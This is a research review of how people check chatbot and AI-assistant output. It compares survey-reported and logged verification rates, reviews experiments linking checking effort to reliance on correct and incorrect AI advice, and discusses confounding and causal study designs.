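Asking people how they check AI output is easy, and it can reveal checks that don't appear in browser logs, such as a call to a colleague. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) lists seven ways of verifying a chatbot's response and asks people to rate each from "never" to "always". They include looking online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, comparing several chatbots, and talking to a friend or an expert. Another is asking the AI for a confidence rating, which brings in no outside evidence. The ratings don't show which responses a person checked, so someone who answers "often" to all seven may still not have checked the one that was wrong.

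Surveys find high rates of checking. The 75% that Kelley and colleagues found in the United States in May 2025 came from an open-ended question, so respondents decided for themselves what counted as checking, and some included reading the output for grammar or tone. Only 25% of those who gave a usable answer described comparing the output with other sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

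Another survey, *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), found that 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria reported cross-checking AI output. Participants came mainly through social media and professional networks, and about 79% used AI every day. Anyone who reported cross-checking with any outside source counted as a verifier, however rarely they did it. Most verifiers named only one source, and about two-thirds of the sample reported using Google to cross-check.

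Logged rates are much lower. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded what they did with the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. In about 1% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, people clicked on a source the summary cited.

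These results have different denominators, so the gap between them need not mean that people exaggerate how much they check. Suppose 100 people each see 20 chatbot answers with five links each, and 75 of them check two answers by opening one link in each. Then 75% of the people check at least sometimes, but they check 7.5% of all the answers (150 of 2,000) and click on 1.5% of all the links (150 of 10,000).

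The denominator also affects how to read Ouyang and Narechania's 12% click rate, but the paper's main text doesn't specify whether that is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per response, so if the rate is a share of references, students opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable amount of checking. If it is a share of answers, they opened a reference for only about one answer in eight.

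The tasks also differed. Ouyang and Narechania's students knew they had to judge accuracy, while the people in the Google study were doing their own searches, many of which probably needed no check. Chapekis and colleagues also counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the results pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw in March. Opening an ordinary search result to check the summary didn't count as clicking on a cited source. But even if every click on an ordinary result was a check, those clicks occurred in only 8% of visits to pages with a summary, and about nine visits in ten included neither kind of click.

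Counting clicks on citations probably underestimates how much people check. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened, because those who checked nearly always went elsewhere. To find out whether people overstate their checking, a researcher would have to log how they check particular answers and then ask them about those same answers.

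### What to record

A study that links checking to reliance should record at least effort, coverage, selectivity and outcome. Two measures of effort are enough, as long as researchers don't treat them as measures of quality: the time between seeing the advice and submitting a final answer, and the number of independent sources opened. For the outcome, the study should record the final answer and, because that may be a lucky guess, also ask the person directly whether the chatbot was right.

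The data should have one row for each person and question, with a column for whether the AI was right. Comparing rows then shows selectivity, meaning how much more a person checks wrong answers than right ones. Totals for each person lose this information. For example, if the AI gets three of six questions wrong, a person who opens two pages per question has the same total, 12 pages, as a person who opens four for each wrong answer and none for the right ones.

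With separate rows, a researcher can also test whether people who generally check more rely on AI better, and whether a given person does better on the questions they check more than usual. Yazan and colleagues split their counts this way. The two answers can differ, because a knowledgeable person may do well even on questions they barely check.

Researchers usually can't control the sources in a workplace, so a practical compromise is to record effort on every case but measure coverage only on cases with planted errors. For the remaining cases, they can report how much people checked, but not how well.

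## What studies that measured both have found

Six studies recorded both how hard people worked on an AI's output and how good their final decisions were. When people searched the open web or thought for longer, their decisions showed little reliable improvement. In two studies, one on hiring and one on prescribing, people who checked more made better decisions. Both gave participants a source that could expose the AI's errors. This is probably the main reason their results differ from the others, although the studies also differ in other ways.

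### Opening more pages

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to everyday chatbot use, because participants could open any page they liked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI-generated summary) on all six questions, and 63 never did. The other 54 did so on some questions but not others. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking other sources only under certain conditions. At least 61 of those 115 had therefore opened ordinary pages on every question or on none. Some of them may have used a second chatbot selectively, but whether they checked seems to have depended more on habit than they realised.

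People also showed almost no selectivity, checking wrong answers no more often than right ones. In a model predicting whether a person opened any ordinary page, the coefficient for the chatbot being right was 0.02 (p = .922). People were also not reliably more or less likely to open other AI sources or message the chatbot when it was wrong.

The researchers then tested whether people who had opened more ordinary pages were more likely to answer correctly in the 597 cases where the chatbot was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation, or nearly three more pages, was associated with about 8% better odds of a right answer (log-odds coefficient 0.08, standard error 0.14, p = .585). The data are compatible with anything from 18% worse odds to 43% better, so they rule out a large benefit from opening more pages, but not a modest one.

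The choice of questions made a benefit harder to find. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions on topics where sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants did worst on a question that asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, for France, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access. Telling the two apart takes some familiarity with legal wording.

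An invented example shows why reading more pages might not help in such cases. Suppose 30% of the pages on a question support the right answer, 40% support the wrong one and the rest support neither, and people lean towards whichever answer more of their pages support. After one page, 30% of people lean towards the right answer and 40% towards the wrong one. After three pages, the figures are 30% and 46%. The extra reading doesn't make people more likely to favour the right answer, and it gives more of them a reason to accept the error.

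The statistical model may also have hidden some of the benefit of checking. It adjusts for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which they rated after answering. Someone whose check revealed that the chatbot was wrong would probably then rate the question as difficult for it, so the adjustment would remove part of the effect of a successful check from the coefficient for pages. The rating did predict accuracy strongly. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to be right when it was wrong (0.91) and to be wrong when it was right (−1.55), which suggests general suspicion at least as much as successful checking.

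The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it also removes some of the people who checked least and relied most, which would weaken any link between checking and reliance.

Opening other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, did predict accuracy (coefficient 0.20, p = .008, across all 1,194 answers). Yazan and colleagues split this link into a between-person part (whether people who opened more AI sources got more answers right) and a within-person part (whether a person did better on questions where they opened more AI sources than usual).

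People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate (between-person coefficient 0.29, p < .001), but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them than usual (within-person coefficient 0.00, p = .978). This pattern fits better with a difference between the people themselves than with a benefit from each extra source. However, people may also consult more sources when a question is hard, which would hide a real benefit.

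This split combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show who caught errors. Separate models suggest that AI sources mostly helped people accept right answers. The coefficient was 0.53 (p = .019) when the chatbot was right and 0.11 (p = .329) when it was wrong. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true difference may be small. For ordinary pages, both the between-person and within-person figures were about zero.

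By contrast, people did slightly better on questions where they sent the experiment's own chatbot more messages than usual (0.15, p = .037). This chatbot could search the web before replying, so a follow-up question might turn up new evidence. But the link was not reliable when the researchers looked at right and wrong chatbot answers separately.

The browser extension made this detail possible, but it may also have skewed the results. Most people who began the survey left after reading that they would have to install it, so those who stayed may be unusual. Some participants may also have searched in a separate window that the extension couldn't track.

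*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* had 192 people answer eight medical questions with a chatbot that was right on four of them. They could open the links it provided or use a search tool. One group saw no sign of how certain the chatbot was. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. People who saw a score for each step searched less and visited links less often, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking, but they didn't agree with the chatbot more. People who saw shaded words did agree with it more.

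None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest this may be because the questions were so hard. They had deliberately chosen questions that popular search engines couldn't readily answer, so extra searching was unlikely to help. A drop in checking can still be an improvement if it is selective, but the total amount of checking isn't enough to tell whether it was.

### Thinking for longer

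Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, so any extra effort went into the question and the chatbot's advice. Each of the 397 people in the analysis saw advice in one of four forms. The plain form gave an answer and an explanation. The other three added a disclaimer telling people to verify the information, highlighted the words the chatbot was least certain of, or gave the reasoning without the final answer.

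The table shows results for the law-school logic questions in cases where a person's first answer differed from the chatbot's. The gaps are calculated from the published rates.

| Form of advice | Time on the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Shortest | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | Close to plain | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | Longer | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
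| Final answer left out | Longest | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer added the least time and produced the widest gap. Highlighting made people take significantly longer, but it mainly made them less willing to follow advice of either kind. Leaving out the answer added the most time and about doubled the gap, but the improvement in the ratio of the two rates, the researchers' own measure, was not significant (p = .09).

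In the bean-counting task, spending more time was not associated with better reliance. When the advice left out the final estimate, people spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, as people who saw plain advice. Counting advice as followed when people moved more than halfway to the chatbot's number, they followed 45% of both the advice that would have improved their estimate and the advice that would not. People who saw plain advice followed 80% and 61%, respectively. The researchers' ratio fell from 1.32 with plain advice to 1.01 without the final estimate, but this change was not statistically significant either (p = .1).

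The evidence that the disclaimer worked is also weak. Bo and colleagues compared three forms of advice with the plain form, once on the logic questions and under three definitions of reliance for the beans, which made 12 tests of their ratio. Only the disclaimer on the logic questions had a significant effect (p = .04). If the tests were independent and none of the changes worked, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The bean tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still high enough that the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

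This experiment compares groups who saw different advice, so it doesn't show whether individuals who took longer made better decisions. The stakes were also low, with an average bonus of seven cents.

Some researchers measure engagement by what people learn, on the theory that people who think carefully about AI advice should remember more of it and notice when it is wrong. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this theory with 316 people. Participants read about a fictional person's health and goals and chose the better of two sets of exercises. They answered six questions alone, then 21 with varying kinds of AI help, then six more alone. The AI was wrong on six of the 21. The researchers measured learning by scores on the last six questions, adjusted for the first six,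 and overreliance by how often people answered incorrectly when the AI's help was wrong.

The correlation between how much people learned and how much they overrelied on wrong advice was 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.12. It should have been negative if more engaged people learn more and rely on wrong advice less. The analysis was exploratory, and both scores are noisy because they depend on only a few questions, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If each score had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of its variation reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as about −0.10, which is inside the interval. The result therefore rules out a strong link, but not a weaker one.

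A second experiment with 964 people gave clearer evidence that engagement and overreliance can rise together. Buçinca and colleagues compared showing the AI's recommendation with an explanation against showing only the explanation, which leaves people to work out the answer. Among people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, the explanation alone led to more learning and more overreliance (p = .04 for each). People who scored high showed no such pattern. The learning result is fragile, because learning did not differ significantly in the overall comparison of all six kinds of help.

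The content of the explanations could account for this. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but didn't address the person's goal. For example, it might recommend running to someone who wanted to become more flexible, because running gives the most intense exercise that the person can manage. Someone who read this closely would learn a fact about running that might help on a later question, but might also choose running for a person who needed pilates. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people may overrely on AI because they think too little about an explanation, or because they think about it and find it plausible.

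Learning is an indirect measure of checking, since people can study an explanation without asking whether it is right. Still, the experiment shows that effort spent on the AI's argument can make a wrong answer more convincing, so engagement may not be a reliable sign of appropriate reliance.

### When checking went with better decisions

Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked more also made better decisions. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, acted as recruiters with an AI dashboard. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard opened on an overview that rated every applicant, and participants could click through to the full profiles. For each job, the researchers planted three errors that participants could detect only by checking the profiles. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential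 requirement, and one had a low rating because the dashboard had not recognised an academic title.

People who spent more time on the profiles, clicked more and visited more pages there tended to choose a larger number of suitable applicants. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, so effort accounted for about 8% to 24% of the variation in people's scores. The dashboard also included a transcript of a chatbot's interview with each applicant about personality, which could not expose the errors. Effort spent on the transcripts had weaker correlations with good choices, from 0.12 to 0.23. This is what one would expect if the benefit came more from coverage than from effort in general.

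Kupfer and colleagues also tried to make people check more by warning one group that the dashboard might contain errors and telling them to verify its ratings. On the first job, warned participants visited an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 for the others (p = .03). They chose 4.39 suitable applicants out of five, compared with 4.10, which is not a reliable difference. On the second job, they chose slightly fewer suitable applicants than the other group (4.39 against 4.46), and their reliable increase in checking was in the interview transcripts, which could not reveal the errors.

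People who checked more made better choices, but a warning that led people to check more did not improve their choices. The correlation could partly reflect differences between careful and careless people. The study may also have missed an improvement, because the average score was above four out of five in every group, which left little room for one. The score also counts suitable applicants without separating people who accepted the dashboard's errors from people who rejected its correct ratings.

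Results were similar for prescribing software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. The software gave correct alerts for some patients and no alerts for others. For the rest, it failed to flag the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

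Without alerts, students missed 49% of the unsafe drugs. They missed 8% when the alerts were correct and 78% when the alerts were wrong. They also left out a safe drug 64% of the time when the software raised a false alarm about it, compared with 7% without alerts. The students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen at any time, and the researchers had told them to check alerts against it and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

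The paper on that experiment does not report how often students opened the reference. It reviews earlier work in which people who looked at less of the information that could verify an automated recommendation more often followed it when it was wrong. It also cites experiments in which some people followed wrong recommendations after looking at everything they needed to check them.

In a later simulation, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking directly. Medical students spent a smaller share of their time viewing the reference material when the software gave alerts than when it did not (p < .001). When the alerts were wrong, students who checked less made more prescribing errors. *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that students with alerts were less likely to consult references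 even if the alerts were incorrect.

These results support a link between checking and reliance, and show one way software can weaken that link. A missing alert is especially dangerous because the user has no reason to look anything up. However, the students had little prescribing experience and their mistakes in the simulation could not harm anyone, so the effect may differ in size among practising doctors.

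### Why the results differ

The table below compares what people could have found by checking. The last column is a judgement based on each study's design.

| Study | Sign of effort | Did more effort go with better decisions? | Could people find evidence that settled the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Pages opened | Not for ordinary pages; between people only for AI sources | Often only by weighing conflicting pages |
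| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Searches and links opened | Checking changed without a reliable gain in accuracy | With difficulty |
| Bo and colleagues | Time on the advice | Not consistently | Only by reasoning |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Learning | No | Only by reasoning |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Time, clicks and pages in the profiles | Yes | Yes, in the profiles |
| Lyell and colleagues | Use of drug references | Yes, when the alerts were wrong | Yes, in the references |

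The studies differ most clearly in whether people could open a source that settled the question. A recruiter who opened the right profile could see that an applicant lacked a requirement, and a student who looked up the right drug could see that it was unsafe. Each extra page therefore had a good chance of exposing an error. On the open web, an extra page might repeat the error, contradict it or not mention it.

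Knowing which source to believe also helps. The students in the 2017 prescribing experiment had an explicit rule for disagreements between the alert and the reference, while the people in Yazan's experiment had to decide whether to believe the chatbot, Wikipedia or a news site. Many of them looked for agreement between sources, which works badly when a mistake has spread across many pages. A workplace can similarly name an authoritative source for each kind of claim, which would probably improve checks more than asking people to spend longer on them.

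Which answers people chose to check probably explains less of the difference between studies. Yazan's participants did not check wrong answers more often than right ones, but 82 of them opened ordinary pages for all six questions, so they didn't need to choose well. If their checks had usually succeeded, they would have caught most of the chatbot's errors, and checking should have had a clear benefit in the model.

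Task difficulty also affects how likely a study is to detect a link between checking effort and appropriate reliance, even when people have all the information they need. Bo's logic questions contained everything needed to answer them, but people's first answers were not much better than guesses, and many may not have been able to recognise a flaw in the advice however long they looked at it. A link is also hard to detect when a task is so easy that almost everyone succeeds with little effort. A study is most likely to detect one when people often fail without checking but usually succeed if they check properly.

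How a study measures effort also affects its result. Kupfer's log recorded effort separately for each layer of the dashboard, so it showed how much effort people spent where the errors were. Yazan's page count and Bo's time measure don't separate useful effort from the rest, which makes a real link harder to detect.

The statistics aren't directly comparable either, because they come from methods that could give different answers even with the same data. Kupfer's figures are simple correlations between people, so they may partly reflect stable differences in care or ability. Yazan's coefficient for ordinary pages comes from a model that adjusts for trust, confidence and several other ratings.

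These six studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that a decisive source is what matters. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same questions and the same number of documents, but including a document that settles the question in only half of the participants' sets. The number of documents people open should then be a much better predictor of whether they reject wrong answers in the group that has the decisive document. If it predicts this equally well in both groups, the explanation is wrong, and the studies' results must differ for some other reason, such as the difficulty of the task or the kind of people who took part.

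## Working out whether checking causes better reliance

The recruiters and medical students who checked more made better decisions, but this doesn't prove that checking was the cause. People choose when to check, and whatever leads them to check an answer can also affect whether they get it right. The correlation between checking and correct decisions can therefore be positive even if checking has no effect, or negative even if it helps.

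### How a helpful check can look harmful

Suppose one person makes 200 decisions with an AI's help, 100 easy and 100 hard. The person checks 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones.

| Decisions | Checked | Right after checking | Unchecked | Right without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| All | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 81 (81%) |

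Checking raises the person's accuracy by five percentage points on the easy decisions and 15 on the hard ones. Yet the person is right on only 67% of the checked decisions, compared with 81% of the unchecked ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the checked decisions are hard, and the person often gets hard decisions wrong even after a check.

If the person checked everything, they would get 155 of the 200 decisions right (95 easy and 60 hard). If they checked nothing, they would get 135 right. Checking therefore raises accuracy by ten percentage points on average, although in the simple comparison it appears to lower accuracy by 14.

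A researcher who knows which decisions are hard can estimate the effect of checking correctly by comparing checked and unchecked decisions of the same difficulty. A rough measure of difficulty isn't enough. Suppose ratings from a pilot study sort 80% of the decisions correctly into easy and hard. Among decisions rated easy, the person is right on 78% of those they checked and 87% of those they didn't. Among decisions rated hard, the figures are 62% and 68%. Even after adjusting for these ratings, the researcher would wrongly conclude that checking does harm.

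### Doubt, habit and the AI's confidence

Reverse causation can also distort the comparison, because doubt or difficulty can lead people to check. Checking then reflects the reliance problem instead of shaping it. Suppose someone half remembers that Colombia has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America. They see the chatbot's answer, Venezuela, open a page that doesn't settle the matter, and answer Colombia. The log records a check followed by a right answer, but the person would probably have rejected Venezuela without checking.

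Suppose the chatbot correctly answers Colombia, and someone with a mistaken memory of Venezuela does the same thing. The log then records a check followed by a wrong answer, although the check did not cause the mistake. Doubt can therefore make checking look useful when the AI is wrong and harmful when it is right. A researcher who studies only the AI's wrong answers will tend to overestimate how much checking helps.

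If people check out of habit, doubt explains less of their checking. Pyae argues that frequent chatbot users do check out of habit. When asked which kinds of output they always verify, 68% of respondents chose factual content, 52% chose numbers and 37% chose creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data but still checked every response.

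This weakens one version of the reverse-causation worry, in which people who distrust chatbots both check more and reject more. The version that matters most here, in which doubt about a particular answer leads people to check and reject it, could still be true, because Pyae measured general trust, not doubt about individual answers. A person can trust a chatbot in general and still check one odd-looking figure. When respondents described their doubts, they mentioned specific failures, such as mathematical errors and invented references.

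Routine checking also creates a different problem, because people who check habitually may decide better for other reasons. Suppose careful people check 80% of their decisions and careless people check 20%. Careful people are right 85% of the time and careless people 65%, and checking makes no difference to either group. If both groups make the same number of decisions, people are right on 81% of the checked decisions and 69% of the unchecked ones. The 12-point gap exists only because careful people, who are more accurate anyway, check more often.

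Differences like these can be stable, at least within a session. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help for 20 minutes. Those who overrelied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the last ten.

High confidence displayed by an AI can also reduce checking. In the first stage of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), run in July 2024, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search online, and beside each statement they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, and the researchers adjusted them to match how often such statements were true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than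 when it was 50%.

A well-calibrated AI is usually right when it is confident. People spend the least time on the statements it is confident about, which are also the ones where following it works best, so little checking goes with good results. Newer models are likely to strengthen this pattern. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was highly uncertain about far fewer of the statements than GPT-4o. If people respond to its confidence in the same way, they will spend little time on more of the statements.

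### Why a slow decision need not be a careful one

Time is the easiest sign of effort to record, but decision researchers have argued about what it means. Some inferred that people make fast choices by intuition and slow ones by reflection. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that a choice also takes longer when the options are almost equally attractive.

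They demonstrated this with 25 people who each made 70 choices between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. People made selfish choices faster, in about 2.8 seconds compared with 3.1, because the experiment happened to offer more cases in which the selfish option was clearly more attractive, and people chose it 64% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, selfish and generous choices took equally long, so the difference in speed was not evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

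Krajbich and colleagues then reran an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak in which people who contributed quickly to a shared pot had given more. They varied how much a contribution cost the giver. Depending on the cost, the link between speed and generosity appeared, vanished or reversed.

Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar conclusion, although Rand had co-written the experiment that Krajbich's team reran. They found that people took longest to decide on middling contributions and were quicker to give a lot or very little. They also separated conflict from reflection by showing that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but didn't change how conflicted they felt.

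The same thing can happen when people weigh AI advice. Someone who is 90% sure the AI is right, or 90% sure it is wrong, will probably decide quickly. Someone who thinks the chances are even will take longest and, if these judgements are sound, make the most mistakes. Longer decisions will then tend to be wrong more often, even if every extra second of thought helps.

Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on another experiment about generosity, point out that even if intuitive decisions are fast, a fast decision need not be intuitive. Likewise, a proper check takes time, but a person can take as long without checking anything. Myrseth and Wollbrant also distinguish relative from absolute speed, as *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* notes in its review of this debate. If one group spends 40 seconds on the advice and another spends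 50, both may have had plenty of time to check it.

Response times are still useful when the researcher creates the conflict. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a reply to Krajbich's team, gives the example of a description that makes Paul sound like a doctor when he comes from a group that is 99.5% nurses. In experiments by De Neys and Glumicic, people took about five seconds longer to give the stereotyped answer when the group's make-up contradicted it than when it didn't. The extra time suggests they registered the contradiction, but in one experiment people still gave the stereotyped answer 81% of the time.

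Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) used a similar method in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*. They took questions with a tempting wrong answer and rewrote them so that the tempting answer was correct. For one well-known set of reasoning questions, people answered the rewritten versions faster than the originals.

A researcher can show some people correct AI advice on a question and others incorrect advice. If people take longer over the incorrect advice, they have probably noticed something wrong. That is evidence that they check selectively, but it doesn't show that they identified the error. Comparing the times of two people who saw the same advice gives much weaker evidence, because the slower one may have been less sure.

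### Comparing like with like

A fair measure of selectivity requires choosing at random which answers are wrong. In the second stage of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, in September 2024, which used a real AI, participants judged some statements without seeing the AI's estimates. They did slightly better on the statements the AI was confident about, so part of the 40% difference in time may reflect easier statements rather than the effect of seeing a confident estimate.

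Randomising the AI's errors allows a fair comparison between right and wrong advice, but it doesn't randomise checking or show why some people checked and others didn't. People may check more on the hard questions even among the AI's wrong answers, so the reversal in the worked example can happen there too.

Comparing each person with themselves removes stable differences between people, such as how careful or knowledgeable they are, but it doesn't account for how difficult each decision is. All 200 decisions in the worked example belong to one person, so a within-person comparison would still suggest that checking causes a 14-point drop. Difficulty may also explain why Yazan's experiment found no within-person link. The method also can't use data from people who check every answer or none, as most of Yazan's participants did, because their checking doesn't vary.

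Comparing people who saw the same answer to the same question removes differences in overall difficulty, and a statistical model of the individual decisions can make both comparisons at once. Even together, they don't remove whatever made a particular question doubtful for a particular person on that occasion.

A researcher can measure people's initial doubt by asking how likely the AI's answer is to be right, after they see it but before they can open a source. It is fairer to compare people who report the same doubt about the same answer. The question has to come before any checking because checking changes the doubt, as it may have changed the difficulty ratings in Yazan's experiment.

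Asking participants about doubt can also create it, so the researcher should ask only a random half of them and see whether that half checks more. Even a well-timed rating is imprecise, and adjusting for it may leave much of the distortion, as adjusting for the rough difficulty ratings did in the worked example. These methods can make a causal explanation more plausible, but they can't replace an experiment that changes how much people check.

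### Experiments that changed how hard people worked

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

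When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time if the design forced them to pause (p = .003). Yet across all meals, they picked the right ingredient about equally often, 56% and 57% of the time. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so these figures imply that people followed its right answers about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forced pause.

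The gap between following right and wrong answers therefore widened from about eight points to 19. By that measure, forcing people to stop improved their reliance, although losing some good advice cancelled out most of the gain in accuracy. For the whole decision, including the substitute, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but that drop was not statistically reliable.

It's also unclear whether extra thought caused the improvement. People rated the task as about equally difficult in both kinds of design (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5). Having to answer first may have made them less willing to give up their own answer, whether or not they thought harder about the AI's.

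Buçinca and colleagues found that forced pauses mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In that group, overreliance on the wrong ingredient fell reliably, from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, but that change was not reliable. However, the researchers tested each group separately, and the 20-point drop may not differ reliably from the 13-point drop.

The puzzle experiments by Swaroop and colleagues only partially supported these findings. Without time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed bad recommendations 36% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw it straight away, but the difference was not reliable. How much people enjoyed effortful thinking did not reliably predict overreliance either. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the puzzles may have been engaging enough to make almost everyone think.

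Another way to encourage checking is to make it easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

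Highlighting the route made no reliable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large mazes, which took much more work to solve alone. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow than the highlighting and led to more overreliance. When the researchers coloured the part of the route after the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

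A fourth experiment, with 114 people, again found that highlighting helped in large mazes. It also varied the bonus for each right answer between one cent and 50 cents, and people overrelied less when the bonus was higher. The bonus is better evidence about effort than the highlighting, because it left the maze and the advice unchanged. Highlighting may have made people more willing to check, but it also made each check more likely to succeed, because a blue line beyond a wall makes the error almost obvious.

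Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred effort from overreliance rather than measuring it directly. Their predictions about the bonus also covered only wrong advice, so general suspicion of the AI could explain the drop in overreliance.

Swaroop and colleagues reduced effort by adding countdown clocks to puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Their first experiment switched the clocks on and off for the same 159 people. People kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, which spoiled the comparison between timed and untimed puzzles.

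The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people either clocks throughout or no clocks at all. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately, people with clocks spent 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 for people without, and followed 59% of bad recommendations, compared with 41% (p = .008). Their accuracy score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 compared with 0.77, partly because the AI was often right and some of its poorer recommendations still earned half marks.

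Swaroop and colleagues review other studies of time, which had mixed results. Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time were less inclined to accept the AI's answer against their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues studied people who had already answered before they saw the advice, and found that those given less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. In both cases, people short of time may have kept whichever answer they had seen or chosen first. If so, time pressure would increase overreliance in ordinary chatbot use, where the AI's answer comes first, and underreliance in two-stage experiments, where people answer before seeing the advice.

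In their second stage, Agarwal and colleagues varied effort by showing people the AI's estimates for only a random subset of statements. Seeing the estimates reduced the share of statements for which people reported using an outside source from 69% to 63%, and the share for which they clicked a Google link from 42% to 37%. Average time fell from 48 to 45 seconds. Most of the reduction came on statements where the AI was confident.

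The drop in effort did little harm overall. The researchers estimated what people would have concluded from their own information alone, and found that seeing the AI's estimates made those conclusions 0.1 points less accurate, a difference indistinguishable from zero. On statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, the loss was 2.7 points. But Dell'Acqua (2022), whose experiment Agarwal and colleagues discuss, found that a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and led to worse decisions overall. The harm from checking less probably depends on how much checking people give up and how much it would have found.

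### Using random assignment as an instrument

An experiment that randomly encourages some people to check AI output directly measures the effect of the encouragement, but not the effect of checking, because some people will check anyway and others never will. Economists estimate the effect of checking by using the random assignment as an instrument, which is something that changes how much people check and affects their decisions in no other way.

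Suppose a researcher gives half the participants a button that opens a relevant source in one click. Without the button, 30% of people check and 66% answer correctly. With it, 60% check and 72% answer correctly. The estimated effect of a check is the change in accuracy divided by the change in checking:

Effect of a check = (72% − 66%) ÷ (60% − 30%) = 20 percentage points

This estimate applies only to people who check because the button makes it easy, not to those who would have checked anyway or those who ignore the button. It also requires that the button doesn't make anyone check less, though it could if people find it patronising.

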